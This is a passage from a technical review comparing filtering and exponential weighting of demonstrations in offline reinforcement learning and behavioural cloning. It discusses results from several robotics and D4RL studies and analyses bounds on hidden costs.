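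### Discarding whole recordings

Weighting did better with a different kind of model. In return-conditioned cloning, the network receives a target return as an extra input and learns which actions go with which returns. After training, the user asks for a high return. In 2022, *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared two ways of preparing data for such a model, using nine D4RL locomotion data sets and ten training runs for each.

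One method kept the top 10% of recordings by return. The other sampled recordings with exponential weights, setting T to the gap between the highest return and the 90th percentile. These weights weren't purely exponential, because they also included a correction for how many recordings fell into each band of returns, which further favoured rare high returns.

| | All recordings equally | Exponential with correction | Top 10% |
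|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.6 | 61.7 | 56.5 |
| With a conservative penalty | 73.1 | 76.5 | 71.8 |

The conservative penalty trains the model to keep imitating good recordings when the user asks for a higher return than any in the data. Both weighting and filtering lowered the average score without this penalty. When it was added, weighting raised the score, but filtering still did slightly worse than using all the data. About half of the gap between weighting and filtering under standard training came from a single data set, where weighting scored 69.1 and filtering scored 46.0.

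The loss of data, which is the paper's explanation, can't be the whole cause. In an earlier paper by Emmons and colleagues, ordinary cloning of the top 10%, with no target return, averaged 74.0 on the same nine data sets, close to the best result in the table. A model trained only on high returns may also see too little variation in its target-return input to learn what that input means. If so, filtering is unsuitable when a model needs to see poor behaviour to tell it apart from good behaviour.

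### Rare good actions and noisy cutoffs

Filters can work even when almost all the data is bad. Grigsby and Qi built data sets in which only 100,000 of nearly seven million recorded steps came from expert policies. On a walking task scored out of 1,000, plain cloning scored 69, while a filter that kept only actions with an advantage above zero scored 502.

They then changed how the program sampled recorded actions for the filter. Instead of sampling them uniformly, it sampled them in proportion to their latest positive advantage estimate raised to the power 0.6. This increased the score to 828. The change makes the filter close to the truncated power weights that solve the Rényi problem, with a threshold at zero and an order α of about 2.7. But part of the gain probably came from fuller batches, because the filter rejects most of each batch sampled uniformly from such noisy data. When nearly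 all the data was good, the change sometimes lowered the score. On one reaching task, the average fell from 451 to 137, although both figures varied widely between runs.

A small experiment with Mountain Car gives clearer evidence that the size of an advantage matters. Grigsby and Qi mixed expert actions with nine times as many deliberately terrible ones, in which the car climbed most of the hill and then turned back. The ordinary filter failed, which they attribute to the value network overestimating the terrible actions just enough for them to pass the cutoff. Sampling by advantage rarely selected these actions and solved the task.

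The same study found that many advantage estimates are so close to zero that random error determines which side of the cutoff they fall on. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) address this with smooth weights in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*. Several value networks each score the demonstrated action and the policy's own action. In one version, the weight is the estimated probability that the demonstrated action is better. In another, it is exp(A/T) − 1, limited to between 0 and 1, where A is the average advantage and T depends on how much the networks disagree.

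Smooth weights provably give a training gradient with less variance than yes-or-no decisions. If a filter keeps a demonstration with probability p, using p as the weight instead has the same average effect and removes the randomness of the decision. A decision that never changes has no randomness to remove, so the benefit should be largest near the cutoff.

The experiments covered eight robotics tasks. The largest gain was on stacking blocks, where the success rate was 0.920, compared with 0.064 for an existing approach. However, these robots also learned from their own practice, with demonstrations as an aid. The exponential version also gives no weight to a demonstrated action that looks worse than the policy's own, so it is partly a filter. The study supports softening a noisy cutoff, but it is weaker evidence about pure exponential weighting of a fixed data set.

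### Do large networks ignore the weights?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used filtering partly because Byrd and Lipton had found that weights in the training objective have little effect on large, flexible networks. A network that can reproduce every recorded action exactly doesn't have to compromise between good and bad ones. It could fit a clumsy action in one situation and a skilled action in a slightly different one. As long as all the weights are positive, a perfect fit is the best solution whatever their values. Filtering avoids this by removing the clumsy action from the data.

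If this happened in practice, shuffling the weights at random should make no difference. Tang, He and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *AWLS*. They froze a trained network that turns an observation and random noise into a robot action, then trained a small second network to adjust the noise so that the output moved towards the demonstrated actions. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to run from 0 to 1 and used weights exponential in the rescaled advantage, which ranged from 1 to about 20.

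The table gives average success rates on four simulated tasks for a robot hand, such as opening a laptop and turning a tap.

| Training of the second network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (frozen network alone) | 54.0% |
| Equal weights | 55.9% |
| Exponential weights, shuffled between actions | 55.3% |
| Top 50% of demonstrations, equal weights | 60.2% |
| Exponential weights | 62.2% |

Shuffling kept the same set of weights but broke their connection with the quality of the actions, and nearly all of the gain disappeared, so the weights clearly had an effect here. But the trainable network had only about one million parameters, compared with about 255 million in the frozen one, so it may not have been flexible enough for Byrd and Lipton's problem to arise.

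The experiments in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* are a better test of large networks. Weighting examples in the objective worked at least as well as sampling them by weight, which doesn't rely on the network responding to weights in its objective. The argument that large networks may not respond to those weights therefore looks weak as a general reason to filter, although it could still matter when training continues until the network fits every example.

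The two-point lead of exponential weights over the filter is much less certain than the effect of shuffling. Tang and colleagues describe 20 test episodes per task for each of three training runs, or 240 per method. If those episodes were independent, chance alone would give the difference a standard error of about 4.4 points. (Some of the reported rates, such as 36.8% on one task, can't come from 60 episodes, so the paper may average over more tests than it describes.)

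The lead also depends on the temperature. In a separate set of training runs, exponential weights scored between about 58.5% and 61.5% at four temperatures, a range that includes the filter's 60.2%. When the advantages were not rescaled, exponential weights scored between 37% and 48.5%, worse than no extra training. Tang and colleagues tested the filter with only one kept fraction. Their filter also ranked whole demonstrations by average advantage, while the exponential weights applied to individual actions, so the two methods differed in more than the weighting rule.

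The filter had little bad behaviour to remove in this experiment, because all the demonstrations came from a skilled policy. Tang and colleagues also tested their method on deliberately noisy demonstrations and on real robots, where it completed 65 of 100 attempts compared with 45 for the frozen network. They didn't include the filter in those tests.

### Filtering and weighting as separate choices

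In *SPAR*, Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026) treated the two rules as independent options. Their method first clones the demonstrations, then freezes the cloned policy and learns corrections to it. Training can use a filter that rejects examples with advantages below zero, exponential weighting, or both. They measured each advantage relative to the cloned policy's own action and divided it by a measure of uncertainty, which makes a given temperature more comparable between tasks.

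The table gives D4RL scores for two locomotion tasks, a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, and a large maze.

| Rule | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Pen | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 99.0 | 87.8 | 56.4 | 45.0 |
| Filter only | 98.6 | 93.3 | 64.8 | 32.5 |
| Exponential, T = 0.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 56.9 | 48.3 |
| Exponential, T = 0.3 | 94.9 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Exponential, T = 1 | 101.5 | 88.6 | 56.3 | 65.0 |
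| Filter and exponential, T = 0.3 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 65.4 | 30.0 |
| Filter and exponential, T = 1 | 101.9 | 96.1 | 65.5 | 40.0 |

In the locomotion tasks, which give rewards at every step, the choice made little difference on Hopper, but filtering helped on HalfCheetah. In the maze, which gives a reward only at the goal, filtering did worse than no selection, and adding exponential weights to the filter didn't fix this.

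Zhao and colleagues explain that a good route through the maze may have to combine parts of different recordings. The steps that connect those parts often have advantages near zero, so small errors can push them below the cutoff and break the route. Exponential weighting keeps these steps. At T = 0.3, an action with an advantage of −0.1 still gets 72% of the weight of an action with an advantage of zero.

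This seems to contradict the earlier maze results, in which QFIL's filter succeeded and exponential weighting failed, but the two comparisons differ in ways that could reverse the outcome. QFIL sets its cutoff separately for each situation, so it usually keeps some examples of a connecting step, while a cutoff at zero advantage can remove them all. Zhao and colleagues also rescaled the advantages before exponentiating them, which avoids a temperature far too high for the scores. Together, the two papers suggest that the type of cutoff and the scaling matter more than whether a task has sparse rewards.

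Exponential weighting is less stable than its best results suggest. On the pen task, it scored 76.2 at T = 0.3 but about the same as no selection at both neighbouring temperatures. This 20-point peak may not replicate, and the table has no error bars. The plain filter has no temperature to adjust, so comparing it with the best of three exponential settings also favours exponential weighting. Exponential weights beat uniform ones on every task, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, but only at the best temperature. On Hopper, two of the three temperatures did worse than no selection.

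Their method has other components that may affect the comparison. On most tasks it also applies the weights to corrections it generates itself, and at run time it ignores any correction whose estimated benefit is too small. The four columns compare the two rules within this system, which differs slightly from cloning reweighted demonstrations.

### Reward, harm and the trained network

All of these studies measured rewards or success rates, and none measured a harm that the score missed. Carey's games did compare a flawed score with the real goal, but without exponential weighting. None of these studies therefore shows whether the filter's better worst-case guarantee leads to less harm in practice.

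Measuring rare harm would also take far more test runs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran 300 test episodes for each rule on each data set. Even if all 300 had been harmless, the true rate of harm could still have been as high as about 1%. The AWLS tests on real robots had only 20 attempts per task for each method.

A further gap separates the theory from the experiments. The guarantees apply to the target distribution π = wμ, but the robot runs a network that only approximates it. Suppose that the network's policy differs from the target by a total variation distance of δ and that no behaviour costs more than M. The filter's bound then becomes

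average hidden cost ≤ (1/q) · (average hidden cost in the demonstrations) + δM.

If δ is 5%, the top 1% filter's limit on the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster rises from one in ten thousand to about 5%, almost all of it from imperfect cloning. This is a worst case, and the network's errors may be harmless, but filtering doesn't guarantee that. A smaller q tends to increase δ because it leaves fewer examples. The limit for exponential weighting includes the same extra term.

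The 1/q cap depends on sampling actions from the policy, so even a perfect network can exceed it when run differently. If demonstrators take an action 4% of the time, a top 10% filter can raise that to at most 40%. If the action is then the most probable one and the robot always takes it, it becomes 25 times as likely as it was in the demonstrations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested each policy by always taking its most probable action. Wang and colleagues switched off most of the randomness in their policies and found this essential for good results.

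Training a network that predicts a single action to minimize squared error pushes it towards the weighted average of the good actions. When some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average action leads straight into it. Both top-fraction filtering and exponential weighting would give that action no probability, since nobody demonstrated it.

Zhao and colleagues attribute failures in their experiments to this averaging. On recordings that mixed two levels of skill, a version of their system that predicts a single correction scored 1.1 on Hopper and 0.0 on a walking task. A version that can represent several corrections scored 108.7 and 113.4. On the walking task, the cloned policy had scored 109.7 before any attempt to improve it. The single-correction version also adjusted its actions to raise their estimated value, so averaging may not be the only cause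 of the failures.
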